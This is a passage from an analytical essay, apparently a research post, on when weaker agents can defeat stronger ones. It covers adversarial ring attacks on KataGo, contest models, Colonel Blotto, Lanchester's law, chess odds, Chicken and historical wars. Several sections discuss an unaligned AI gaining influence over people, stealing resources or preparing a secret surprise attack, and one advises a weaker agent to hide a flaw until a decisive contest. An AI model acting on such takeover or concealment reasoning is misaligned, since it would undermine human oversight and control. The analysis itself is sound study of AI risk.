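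Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are less common among very strong players. They picture all the ways of playing a game as a spinning top standing on its point, where height represents skill and the width at each height represents how common these circles are at that level. The top is widest around the middle because there are many ways to be fairly good at a game, each with its own weaknesses. It narrows towards the upper end, where players have fewer weaknesses left. They proved that long circles exist in a large class of games, and they found the spinning-top shape in all nine real games they examined.

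Records of human play are consistent with this. *JiangJun* (2023) analysed more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found that non-transitivity was strongest between about 40% and 60% of the way up the rating scale.

Wang and colleagues found a poor player that could beat KataGo, which would have been unlikely if circles became rare as soon as players were better than humans. They cite this as evidence of significant non-transitivity at a very high level. There are two ways to reconcile their result with the spinning top. KataGo may be far from perfect play, even though it is far better than any human, in which case it isn't near the narrow end. Also, records of ordinary games include only the strategies that players normally use. Nobody played like the attacker before Wang and colleagues trained it, so those records could not have included the circle.

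A game's records may therefore make its best players look safer from weaker opponents than they are. A player with a near-perfect strategy, like the one for limit poker, would be safe, but nobody has calculated such a strategy for Go.

### Retraining KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers trained it on the positions it misjudged by starting 0.08% of its training games with the ring attack already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker had lost all 50 games in a test against a version that used only 32 visits.

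Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker for another 1,155 GPU days against retrained versions. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits per move and 17.5% at 100,000.

In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's main developer, who posts on a Go forum as lightvector, had explained why the repair would be slow. A retrained network first gets better at positions a few moves before the capture. The improvement then has to spread to earlier positions over many rounds of training. An attacker who makes the capture inevitable far enough in advance can still win.

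Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and tried a more thorough fix of their own, alternating for nine rounds between training an attacker and retraining KataGo against it. The table includes the earlier results for comparison. The attackers differ between rows because Tseng and colleagues trained several new ones.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
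|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before retraining | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |

The 91% came from an entirely new trick. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't capture one back, because a rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. Training this attacker took 6% as much compute as training KataGo. The attacker did much worse when KataGo searched more, probably because the mistake is only two or three moves deep.

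The other attackers all used rings. *Beyond the Board* reports that the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits won only 27% at 65,536 visits. KataGo's developer added examples of both attacks to its training, but another new attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

The nine rounds did more to protect KataGo. One attacker, which used less than 5% of KataGo's compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The attacker from the last round did better against deep search, winning 42% of games. That is remarkable for such a poor Go player, but KataGo would almost certainly still win a long match, so the attacker can't beat it reliably.

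Each retrained version did well against the attacks it had trained on but badly against variations of them. To a human, the rings differ in minor ways and are about equally easy to defend against, but the network seems to learn each variation almost separately.

### Would a different kind of network help?

All the Go programs known to lose to the ring attack probably used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring areas of the board. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network may learn a local method for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this method fails on large rings.

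Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program was weaker than KataGo but reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. An attacker trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Wang and colleagues' original attacker, which had never trained against a transformer, still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

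So convolutional networks can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that only plays against itself never faces a different style of play, so it may settle into habits that work well against its own. Rings seldom come up in such games, so the program gets little practice at judging them. Self-play is only the most plausible remaining explanation, and a much larger transformer might still avoid the problem.

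### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has since changed to transformers too. By September 2026, its website described training with the new networks as fast and healthy. AI Sensei, a company that sells analysis of Go games, says in *Transformers are here* that the new networks misread complicated fights less often.

Some evidence suggests that transformers could also handle circular patterns better. In 2025, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* introduced a network that alternates transformer layers with more conventional ones. It handled circular patterns better and raised the win rate on a full-size Go board from 53.6% to 60.9% against a set of KataGo models. But this result calls for caution, because from 2022 to 2024 each improved version looked safe until someone trained a new attacker against it. Published tests of that kind seem to stop at the May 2024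 version.

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap. He probably didn't win by finding a flaw in KataGo's play. The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), reports that in the deciding game Shin avoided fights and built up secure territory, winning by 11½ points. The handicap had put him about 18½ points ahead before the first move. He also had five hours to think, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds.

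Shin's win was still a surprise, because KataGo had overwhelmingly beaten other professionals who had the same handicap. But Shin won by playing good Go under rules that favored him. Pelrine, a weaker player, had given KataGo a nine-stone handicap and won, although against a much older version.

### What a real rival would allow

The attack on KataGo required many practice games against KataGo or a copy of it. KataGo also had to stay the same while the attacker learned, and still have the flaw in the actual games.

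Practice games are easy to get against a program that anyone can download, and much harder to get against a secret military system. A weaker agent might practise on a similar public system and hope that the two share flaws. After training only against KataGo, Wang and colleagues' attacker won just 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another strong program. People did much better because they understood the idea behind the attack and could adjust it to each program. A weaker agent that could understand a flaw in general terms would need fewer practice games than one that only learned a pattern of moves.

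Few serious rivals would stay the same for long. Suppose an attacker wins 97% of games until the stronger side repairs the flaw, and none after that. The attacker would come out ahead on average in a 100-game match only if the flaw lasted at least 52 games. A person who lost a ring of stones would watch for rings in the next game. KataGo's network doesn't learn during a match, and most AI systems today also run with fixed networks. However, developers can update those networks, and some systems can keep notes.

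The stronger side may not need to understand the flaw to lose less often. Suppose it has a second, much weaker Go program that lacks the blind spot and always beats the attacker. If it picks between the two programs by coin toss before each game, the attacker's win rate falls from 97% to 48.5%. The weaker program would do worse against ordinary opponents, so this makes sense only after the stronger side has started losing to the attacker.

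Repairs also take less compute than attacks. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as retraining KataGo. A stronger agent that waits for each attack before retraining needs only the smaller amount, but it loses games in the meantime. To remove flaws before a one-time contest, it has to find them first, which means spending the compute to train attackers as well. A weaker agent therefore does best to keep a flaw secret until a contest that matters.

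The hardest of these questions is how long flaws will persist in more general AI systems. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easiest places to remove them, because the rules are fixed, the attacker can make only legal moves, and the program is already far better than humans. A system that operates in the open world can be attacked in many more ways, including through the software it runs on. On the other hand, a novice can learn to avoid the ring attack from a short explanation. KataGo can't use such an explanation, but an AI system that understands language could read it, or work it out after a defeat.

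The stronger agent can also study the weaker one, as the strong language models did in Yang's horse-racing experiment. But studying an opponent doesn't always help. Niemeijer could study Ataraxos between their Stratego games and still lost heavily. The people who attacked KataGo had far more practice than he did, and KataGo wasn't looking for flaws in their program, where a rival that looked would have found many.

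### Correcting a stronger forecaster

A forecaster can also exploit a rival's flaws if it sees the rival's forecasts before making its own. Suppose a stronger forecaster is 90% confident in every answer but right only 80% of the time. A weaker one could copy each answer but state 80% confidence. The copier's average Brier score would be 0.16, better than the stronger forecaster's 0.17, even though the copier knew nothing about the events.

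About 100 past forecasts would usually reveal overconfidence of that size. By MacKay's formula, the copier would then need up to 400 new questions for its lead to reach two standard deviations. In that time, the stronger forecaster could make the same correction from its own record, as some of the forecasting bots on Metaculus could have done, so the copier has a lasting advantage only over a forecaster that never checks how often it was right.

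## Which kinds of contest favour the weaker side?

A stronger agent can fix a flaw once it knows about it, but it often can't change the rules of the contest. Some rules make a slightly stronger side almost certain to win, others leave the weaker side a large share of what is at stake, and a few make the weaker side the favourite.

### How sharply a contest rewards strength

Economists who study lobbying, lawsuits and wars use contest success functions, which convert the strengths of two sides into their chances of winning. The most common one gives a side of strength x, facing an opponent of strength y, a chance of

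p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

Strength here means the resources a side commits multiplied by how well it uses them. The exponent m measures how decisive the contest is.

| m | Chance with half the opponent's strength | Chance with 90% of the opponent's strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 49% |
| 1 | 33% | 47% |
| 3 | 11% | 42% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 26% |

Neumann and Gros's formula for board games is the same one, with compute as the strength and α in place of m.

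The side with less effective strength is never the favourite, whatever the value of m, but a less capable agent can have more effective strength if it has enough extra resources. An agent half as skilled as its opponent but with three times the resources has 1.5 times the effective strength, so it wins 60% of the time when m is 1 and 77% when m is 3. A less capable agent should therefore seek decisive contests if its resources more than make up for its lower skill, and avoid them if they fall short.

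In this formula, only the ratio between the two sides matters, so 50 units against 100 is the same contest as 500 against 1,000. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative that depends on the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

The Elo formula calculates each side's chance of winning from the difference between their ratings. If a contest follows the same form, with units in place of ratings and a scaling factor k of 0.04, a side with 50 units against 100 has a 12% chance of winning, and a side with 500 against 1,000 has about one chance in 500 million.

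A side that doesn't fight loses everything under the ratio formula but keeps something under the difference formula. Hirshleifer gives an example of the difference formula with a prize worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side commits about 66 units, and the second does best to commit nothing and keep 7% of the prize.

Hirshleifer expects the ratio formula to fit battles on open ground with full information, and the difference formula to fit conflicts with hiding places, poor information and tired victors. Ewerhart notes that accounts of military practice support the difference formula, because each extra unit of force seems to raise the chance of winning by more than the last until the forces are equal, and by less after that. The ratio formula has stronger theoretical support, because Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya find that all four of the main ways to derive contest functions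 can produce it.

### The paradox of power

Both formulas take the two sides' efforts as given, but a side with fewer resources may choose to put a larger share of them into fighting. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) argues that poorer sides often improve their position relative to richer ones for this reason.

The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* work through a simple case in which m is 1 and two nations that are equally good at fighting compete for a prize neither yet owns. If the prize is worth 100, each nation spends 25 in equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its spending alone. One more unit of spending would raise a nation's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth one unit, so the nation would gain nothing from it.

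This is true however rich the nations are. If one has 1,000 units and the other has 30, each spends 25, which is 2.5% of the first nation's wealth and 83% of the second's. Each wins half the time and gains an average of 25 units after subtracting what it spent. On average, the poor nation goes from 30 units to 55, and the rich one only from 1,000 to 1,025.

The poor nation can no longer match its rival's spending if it has less than a quarter of the prize's value. If it has 9 units, it spends them all, the rich nation spends 21, and the poor nation wins 30% of the time. The poor nation still ends with 30 units on average, more than three times what it started with, but the rich nation now gains more units.

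The paradox applies to a side that has fewer resources, so an agent that is only less skilled can't count on the same help. Suppose both nations are rich, but one gets half as much out of each unit it spends. Both then spend about 22 units, so the less skilled nation doesn't fight any harder than its rival, and it wins only a third of the time. Its average gain is 11, and its rival's is 44.

In this model, each side spends in proportion to how much it values the prize. If the less skilled nation values the prize three times as much as its rival does, it spends three times as much and wins 60% of the time, provided it has the resources. An agent fighting for its survival against a rival with little at stake might be in this position. But the rival might value victory more than it first appears, for example because winning would remove a future competitor.

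The paradox also holds only if the contest is not too decisive. Hirshleifer finds that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one once the decisiveness parameter, m, is high enough.

### Colonel Blotto

A weaker side can also compensate by choosing where to fight. In 1921, the mathematician Émile Borel introduced a game about this, now called Colonel Blotto. Two players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields. Whoever sends more to a field wins it, and each player tries to win as many fields as possible.

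Suppose there are ten fields, and the stronger player has 100 units to the weaker player's 50. If the weaker player sends 5 units to every field, the stronger player can send 10 to each and win them all. The weaker player does much better by abandoning some fields. Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal forces in 2006, and Roberson and Kvasov (2008), in *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game*, restate the solution. For these numbers, it works as follows:

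- The stronger player sends a random number of units to each field, with every amount from 0 to 20 equally likely.
- The weaker player leaves each field empty half the time and otherwise also sends a random amount from 0 to 20.
- Each player coordinates its choices so that they add up to exactly the force it has.

The weaker player sends as much on average as the stronger player to the fields where it fights, so it wins half of those fields, or a quarter of all ten. As long as the gap in forces isn't too large, the share of fields the weaker player wins is half the ratio of its forces to its opponent's.

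If the gap is larger, the weaker player does worse than this rule predicts. Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, gives the exact share for a weaker player with force A against force B on n fields:

2/n − 2B/(n²A)

This applies when A/B is between 1/(n − 1) and 2/n. With an eighth of its opponent's force and ten fields, the weaker player wins 4% of the fields, rather than the 6.25% expected under the simpler rule. It concentrates its whole force on about two fields at a time. With eight fields it wins nothing, because the stronger player can match its entire force on every one. With 16 or more it wins 6.25%. More fields therefore help the weaker player, but only up to a point.

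The weaker player can do better if the stronger player has other uses for its forces. Roberson and Kvasov study a version of the game in which players keep whatever they don't send. Suppose each of the ten fields is worth 10 units, the weaker player has 18 units and the stronger player has 100. If unused forces were worthless, the stronger player would send everything and the weaker player would win about 9% of the fields. If players can keep unused forces, the stronger player sends only 30 units on average, and the weaker player wins 30% of the fields. As in the paradox of power, the stronger player holds back because winning more isn't worth the extra forces.

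The weaker player still wins less than half the fields in every version of the game described so far. But an attacker may need only one field to win everything, just as an intruder needs only one way into a building. An attacker with 50 units can send them all to a field chosen at random. A defender with 100 units can match that on only two of the ten fields, so the attacker succeeds at least 80% of the time.

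All of this depends on secrecy, because a stronger player that learned where the weaker one had sent its forces could send slightly more to the same fields and win every one.

### Can many weak copies beat one strong agent?

In 1916, the engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of battles in which every unit can fire at every enemy unit. Let A and B be the numbers on each side, and a and b the rates at which one unit on each side destroys enemy units. Then

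dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

The quantity aA² − bB² therefore stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, side A still has units left when side B has none. Under this rule, known as Lanchester's square law, numbers matter more than quality because a larger force does more damage and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

A force half as effective per unit therefore needs √2 (about 1.41) times as many units to be equal. With 200 units against 100, it destroys the enemy and has about 141 left. In a narrow pass where units can only fight one at a time, quality and numbers count equally.

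| How much better each stronger unit is | Numbers needed if all can fire at once | Numbers needed if they fight one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.41 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 100 times |

Lanchester's battles involve no luck, so the side with more effective strength always wins. Hirshleifer points out that they are the extreme case of the ratio formula, in which m is infinitely large.

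A similar comparison appears in a model of theft between AI systems. Each of N simple AIs has a probability p of stealing one coin, and a single advanced AI has a probability q of stealing C coins. The simple AIs steal more on average if Np is greater than Cq, so either side could win, depending on the numbers. If p is 1%, q is 50% and C is 100, more than 5,000 simple AIs are needed to steal more than the advanced one.

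The arithmetic is right, but the model assumes that every extra copy adds as much as the first. It also adds up the Elo ratings of cooperating AIs, which can't be correct, because two chess players rated 1500 don't play like one rated 3000. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating wouldn't change the predicted result of any game between two players, but it would add 2,000 points to the supposed strength of a pair.

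Extra copies can help a lot if a single success is enough and it is obvious when a copy has succeeded. For example, if each copy has an independent 1% chance of guessing a password, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 500 copies will guess it. But if 70% of the passwords are of a kind that none of the copies would ever try, no number of copies can succeed more than 30% of the time.

Extra copies help less when the group has to combine its judgements. If the copies' errors have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the average of n copies is only as accurate as the average of

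n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6 independent ones, a hundred are worth 4.8, and no number is worth more than 5. Copies of the same model are likely to have a higher correlation than that. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the copies make in the same direction, which may be why 274 forecasting bots did worse than the best ten.

Lanchester's law assumes that units are lost one at a time, but copies of a program also share weaknesses, so an attack that disables one copy may disable all of them.

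The most important limit is that the stronger agent can also make copies, so the outcome depends on how many each side can run. Suppose both sides have the same amount of compute, but the stronger model takes ten times as much to run. The weaker side can then run ten times as many copies. Under the square law, the stronger side wins only if each of its copies is more than 100 times as effective. If copies fight one at a time, each needs to be only more than ten times as effective. A weaker model that takes less compute to run could therefore win a contest that lets all its copies act at once, if their errors are different enough and no single attack can disable them all.

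### How much material makes up for less skill in chess?

Chess players have long evened out unequal games by giving odds, which means removing some of the stronger player's pieces. An amateur with an estimated rating of about 1100 played Stockfish 14, rated about 3549, with these odds in the amateur's favour. Without odds, the Elo formula predicts that the amateur would score less than one point per million games.

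The amateur won nine games out of ten when Stockfish played without its queen, and about half when it played without its two bishops. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, the amateur needed about 50 games to win one. The amateur lost every game in which Stockfish was missing only a knight.

The amateur tried to avoid obvious blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual piece values, the amateur started with 39 points and the stronger player, who had no queen, started with 30, so the amateur was 30% ahead. After both sides lose their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18, a lead of 50%. The stronger player also has fewer ways to set traps with fewer pieces on the board.

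But Stockfish isn't designed to play from behind, because it looks for the best move against a strong opponent rather than the one most likely to confuse a weak one. Leela Chess Zero's odds bots use networks trained for games with missing pieces and a search adjusted to suit them, and their results are very different. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that a person needs to be close to the strength of an international master, the title below grandmaster, just to break even in blitz (games of a few minutes) against a bot that starts without its queen.

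Even the best human players now lose blitz games when a bot gives them smaller odds. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players, lost 14–2 to Leela when the bot started without a knight. He then lost 9½–4½ when it started without a rook, although he also moved first in eight of those 14 games.

In March 2026, the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first titled player to achieve a winning score over 30 blitz games against a bot that gave up its queen for a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed and only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, scoring 20–14 despite a losing record on his first day.

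Extra material helps a player more when they have time to use it. In Jerusalem in November 2025, the human players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while the bot moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. Playing without a rook, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of 31 games against opponents with an average rating of 2166. In earlier blitz games with the same handicap, it won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50, whose average rating was 2714. From these games, the project estimates that switching from blitz to slow chess is worth about 600 Elo points to the human. The forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* records that Benjamin, a grandmaster, won a slow match against an earlier version of the bot that played without a knight.

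The project now estimates that a slow match would be even for a player rated about 2400 if the bot is missing a rook, and for one rated about 2600 if it is missing a knight. Both estimates rest on few games, especially the one for the knight. In Jerusalem, no human beat the bot when it was missing a rook without at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish. Some players lost with accuracy above 90%.

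Extra material also helps skilled players more than unskilled ones. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the bots, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points to an international master, 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon lose a piece anyway. A weaker agent may therefore need a much larger lead in resources than its rating suggests.

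We can't infer from the chess results how large a lead the weaker side would need in other contests. Chess allows no reinforcements, and neither side can invent a new piece. In a real conflict, the weaker side could have thousands of times its opponent's resources, but the stronger side could steal some of them or build better weapons.

### Chicken

In the contests described so far, whatever one side doesn't win goes to the other, although both may use up resources competing. In many conflicts both sides can lose, and greater intelligence can then become a handicap.

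In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each chooses whether to swerve or drive straight. The table gives each driver's ranking of the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the first driver's ranking listed first.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| First driver goes straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

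Suppose the first driver in a game of Chicken can predict the second driver's choice perfectly, and the second driver knows this and expects the first to act in its own interest. The second driver can then go straight without fear, because the first will foresee it and swerve to avoid a crash. The second driver gets the best outcome, and the first gets its second-worst. The political scientist Steven Brams called this the paradox of omniscience. In matching pennies, by contrast, a perfect predictor wins every round.

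The economist Thomas Schelling had made a related argument in 1960, that a negotiator can gain by giving up options. The usual illustration is two drivers heading straight at each other, one of whom throws the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver sees this and has to swerve. The tactic takes little intelligence, and a driver who never had a steering wheel is in the same position, so a simple program that always goes straight might do well against a far more capable one.

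The stronger agent could commit first, and probably would if it thinks and acts faster. But a commitment works only if the other side sees it, believes it and responds sensibly. A program that can only go straight won't respond to anything, so committing first against it leads to a crash. A weaker agent may also be unable to verify what a complicated rival has committed to, while the rival can easily read a simple program. Schelling's argument may therefore favour the weaker agent even if it is slower.

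The stronger agent could also adopt a policy of never giving way to anyone who tries to exploit its predictions. This would deter an opponent that understands the policy, and if the stronger agent expects many such contests, it may accept an occasional crash to protect its reputation. In a single contest against an opponent that can't be deterred, the policy only makes things worse.

The stronger agent could also hide its ability to predict. If the weaker driver thinks the stronger one is guessing, going straight looks dangerous again. Or the stronger agent could change the stakes by getting a car strong enough to survive the crash. It might then prefer crashing to swerving, and the weaker driver would have to give way. This last reply is probably the best, but it requires resources or time to prepare as well as intelligence.

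The weaker agent can win reliably at Chicken if it can't back down, its opponent knows that, and a crash would hurt the opponent more than giving way. Being unable to back down doesn't help if the stronger agent can stop the weaker agent's car before it reaches the road.

### Copying the stronger side's plan

A weaker side that can't think of a good plan might be able to copy one. Game theorists use a similar idea, called strategy stealing, to prove results about board games. In Hex, an extra piece never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a piece anywhere and then follow that strategy too. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the first player must have a winning strategy, though the proof doesn't show what it is.

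The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano applies the idea to conflict with AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI (one whose goals differ from people's) could do to gain influence, people could do something equivalent with their own resources. Suppose such an AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. Christiano cites Jessica Taylor's argument that people could expect to keep 99% of the influence over the future. They could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group is as good as the AI at gaining influence, then by symmetry each should end up with the same share as the AI.

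The argument applies to a side with worse plans only if that side can carry out the better ones. It assumes that each group is as effective as the AI, so people would presumably need AI systems of similar ability that they could trust. Without such help, a weaker agent might see its rival's plan and still be unable to follow it.

Over time, an imperfect copy loses more by growing slowly than by starting late. Suppose people start with 99% of all resources and the AI has the other 1%, which it doubles every year. If people also double their resources every year but start a year later, their lead halves once and their share falls to 98%. If they start on time but grow by only 50% a year, their lead shrinks every year, and the AI overtakes them after about 16 years.

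Copying a plan also fails if the plan works only for whoever uses it first. For example, an AI might prepare a surprise attack in secret. People could in principle do the same to the AI, but only if they knew that it existed and was hostile. By the time they saw the AI's plan, it would be too late to copy it.

Even a perfect copy gets only a share of what is left after the fight. In the paradox-of-power model, two equal sides fighting over a prize worth 100 each spend 25, so together they use up half its value.

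The symmetry disappears when one side minds disaster more than the other. Suppose A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and a disaster for both at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A can press a button that gives it a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance of disaster. If A passes, B gets the same choice. Either side can also surrender. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning, with no risk of disaster.

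B would press the button if it got the chance, because it expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing and only 1.5 from passing. A can foresee this, so passing is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore surrenders. It has the same button and moves first, but it can't copy B's indifference to what happens if B loses.

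## Does superior intelligence decide wars?

For real wars we have to rely on the historical record, because nobody can calculate the odds as they can for Colonel Blotto. In the many wars between unequal sides, the smaller side has won surprisingly often, though it wasn't necessarily the less intelligent one.

### Two centuries of unequal wars

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001) studied 197 wars fought between 1800 and 1998. He measured strength by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's total, because powerful countries usually have commitments elsewhere, and included only wars in which that side was still at least five times as strong. In 1965, for example, the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, and North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 troops. Even after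 halving, the United States was about 50 times as strong.

The weak side won nearly 30% of these wars. Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book of the same title gives the figures by half-century.

| Period | Number of wars | Counted as wins for the weak side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 12% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 21% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 35% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51% |

In the last period, Arreguín-Toft has the weak side winning 22 of 43 wars, or 51%, but he counts every stalemate and every unfinished war as a defeat for the strong side. One of these defeats is the Korean War, which ended with the border close to where it had started. Reclassifying just one of the 22 wars as a draw would bring the weak side's share below half.

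Arreguín-Toft attributes the upsets to how the two sides fight. A direct approach aims to destroy the enemy's forces, while an indirect approach aims to break the enemy's will, usually through guerrilla war by the weak side or attacks on civilians by the strong one. When both sides used the same approach, the strong side won 76% of the wars. When they used opposite approaches, as when guerrillas avoid an army that wants a pitched battle, the weak side won 63%.

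Wars of opposite approaches also lasted longer, an average of 4.9 years compared with 2.7 for wars of similar approaches. Unlike a long match, which favours the better player, a long war can help the weaker side, because people in the stronger country expect a quick victory and may give up if it doesn't come. According to Arreguín-Toft, American forces had defeated North Vietnam militarily by 1969, but the war continued and the United States withdrew in 1973.

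A critical review from the French Ministry of Defence, *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013), points out that the sides used opposite approaches in only 22 of the 173 wars whose approaches are known. By its figures, the weak side won about 14 of those wars and 35 of the others, so opposite approaches can't explain most of the upsets. Even in wars where both sides used the same approach, the weak side's share of wins rose from 7% in the early nineteenth century to 32% after 1950.

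Because there are so few wars of opposite approaches, how each one is classified matters. Arreguín-Toft's article describes Vietnam as a war of opposite approaches, but its list of cases at the end marks it as a war in which both sides used the same approach.

### More soldiers or more skill?

Arreguín-Toft's list counts Japan's victories over China in 1895 and Russia in 1905 as wins for the weak side, along with Israel's victories over its Arab neighbours in 1949 and 1967. The losers had more people and soldiers, but the winners generally fought with more skill. If "weaker" meant less capable, these wars would probably count as wins for the stronger side. The record shows that a side with far fewer resources can win, but it doesn't show that a less intelligent side can.

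Even material strength isn't a good guide to who wins. Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* that the standard ratio of two countries' capabilities is barely better than random guessing at predicting how military disputes end. They used machine learning to build a much better measure from the same data, which shows that the simple ratio misses most of the useful information in it.

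Greater intelligence would more likely improve how well commanders use their forces. According to The Dupuy Institute (2016), the military analyst Stephen Biddle treats this skill as an explanation of victory separate from numbers and technology. Some of his best evidence comes from the 1991 Gulf War, in which about 795,000 coalition troops destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost 240 of their own. At the Battle of 73 Easting, American cavalry destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire.

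*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) describes a computer simulation of this battle in which researchers varied two Iraqi mistakes and two American advantages. The Iraqis had parked their tanks behind piles of loose sand, which gave away their positions without stopping American shells, and their forward observers had failed to warn them of the attack. The Americans controlled the air and had thermal sights that worked in a sandstorm.

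| Iraqi mistakes | American advantages | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Both | 2 |
| Poor positions only | Both | about 2 |
| No warning only | Both | 5 |
| Neither | Both | almost 50 |
| Both | Air control only | 16 |
| Poor positions only | Air control only | 39 |
| Both | Neither | 40 |

When the simulated Iraqis made neither mistake, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles despite still having better technology. To correct the mistakes, the Iraqis only had to dig their tanks into the ground and send a warning, which could have been a single word over the radio. A less capable defender that does the routine things properly can therefore take away much of a better attacker's advantage.

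But if the defender made just one of the mistakes, the best-equipped attackers won with almost no losses. Biddle concludes that the better the attacker's technology, the fewer mistakes a defender can survive. This puts a weaker agent at a disadvantage, because it will probably make more mistakes than its opponent and be slower to notice them.

Better technology also wasn't enough without skill. When the simulated Americans arrived in a strung-out column instead of a tight formation, they lost more than 25 vehicles, even though the Iraqis made both mistakes. Similarly, Biddle reports that at the US Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, a resident force that plays the enemy with simulated older Soviet tanks almost always beats visiting units with modern ones.

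These results suggest that skill can matter more than equipment, which supports the view that superior intelligence would be a major advantage in war. But they come from one kind of battle, in which an attacker drives straight at a defender. A good commander who knew the Iraqis were well dug in might have gone around them.

### Gambles, defences and supplies

Weisiger argues that a more intelligent side would not win easily, first because unpredictable opponents would win some of the time even against a perfect intelligence. Weisiger also expects a military AI to have blind spots at first, and enemies would have a strong reason to find them, as attackers found KataGo's.

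A brilliant plan can still be a gamble. In 1940, Germany deceived France and Britain about where its main attack would come, then sent its tanks through the Ardennes forest and conquered France. If the Allied generals had understood the plan sooner and moved their forces, they could have cut off and surrounded the German army. Weisiger argues that a superior AI might find the best available gamble but couldn't make it safe.

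That is true of any single campaign, but a side that consistently finds better gambles will win more often. Some of the risk in 1940 also came from what the Germans didn't know, such as how quickly Allied commanders would react. An AI that could read those commanders' messages or model their decisions would have reduced the risk but not eliminated it.

Third, Weisiger argues that intelligence alone can't overcome a well-prepared defence. Modern firepower destroys forces that gather in the open, so defenders spread out, hide, and give up ground to gain time. An AI might find the route through with the fewest losses, but those losses could still be heavy. Similarly, Weisiger says an AI would have no reliable way to attack computers that aren't connected to any outside network. The Stuxnet worm did damage Iranian centrifuges on an isolated network in about 2009, but that operation took a lot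 of preparation.

New weapons lead to countermeasures. In Ukraine, both sides responded to drones with electronic jamming and simple netting. Any system that gives one side a big advantage becomes the other side's main target, so the stronger side must keep replacing what it loses.

Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, loses 10% of them each day and builds 50 new ones. Its fleet will shrink towards 500, the size at which daily losses equal production. If a better AI halves the loss rate, the fleet stays at 1,000. Doubling production would have the same effect, so an opponent with a weaker AI but twice the factories could maintain a fleet of the same size.

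Weisiger argues that, because of these limits, an advanced military without superior AI would be at a smaller disadvantage than people expect. But Weisiger doesn't claim that the limits cancel out the benefits of superior AI, and expects a military that uses AI well to pull further ahead of one unprepared for modern war.

### Does faster thinking win battles?

Besides making better decisions, an AI could make them much faster. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot in the Korean War, described combat as a repeated loop of observing, orienting (making sense of the observations), deciding and acting. A side that goes through the loop faster can change the situation before its opponent has finished responding to the last change.

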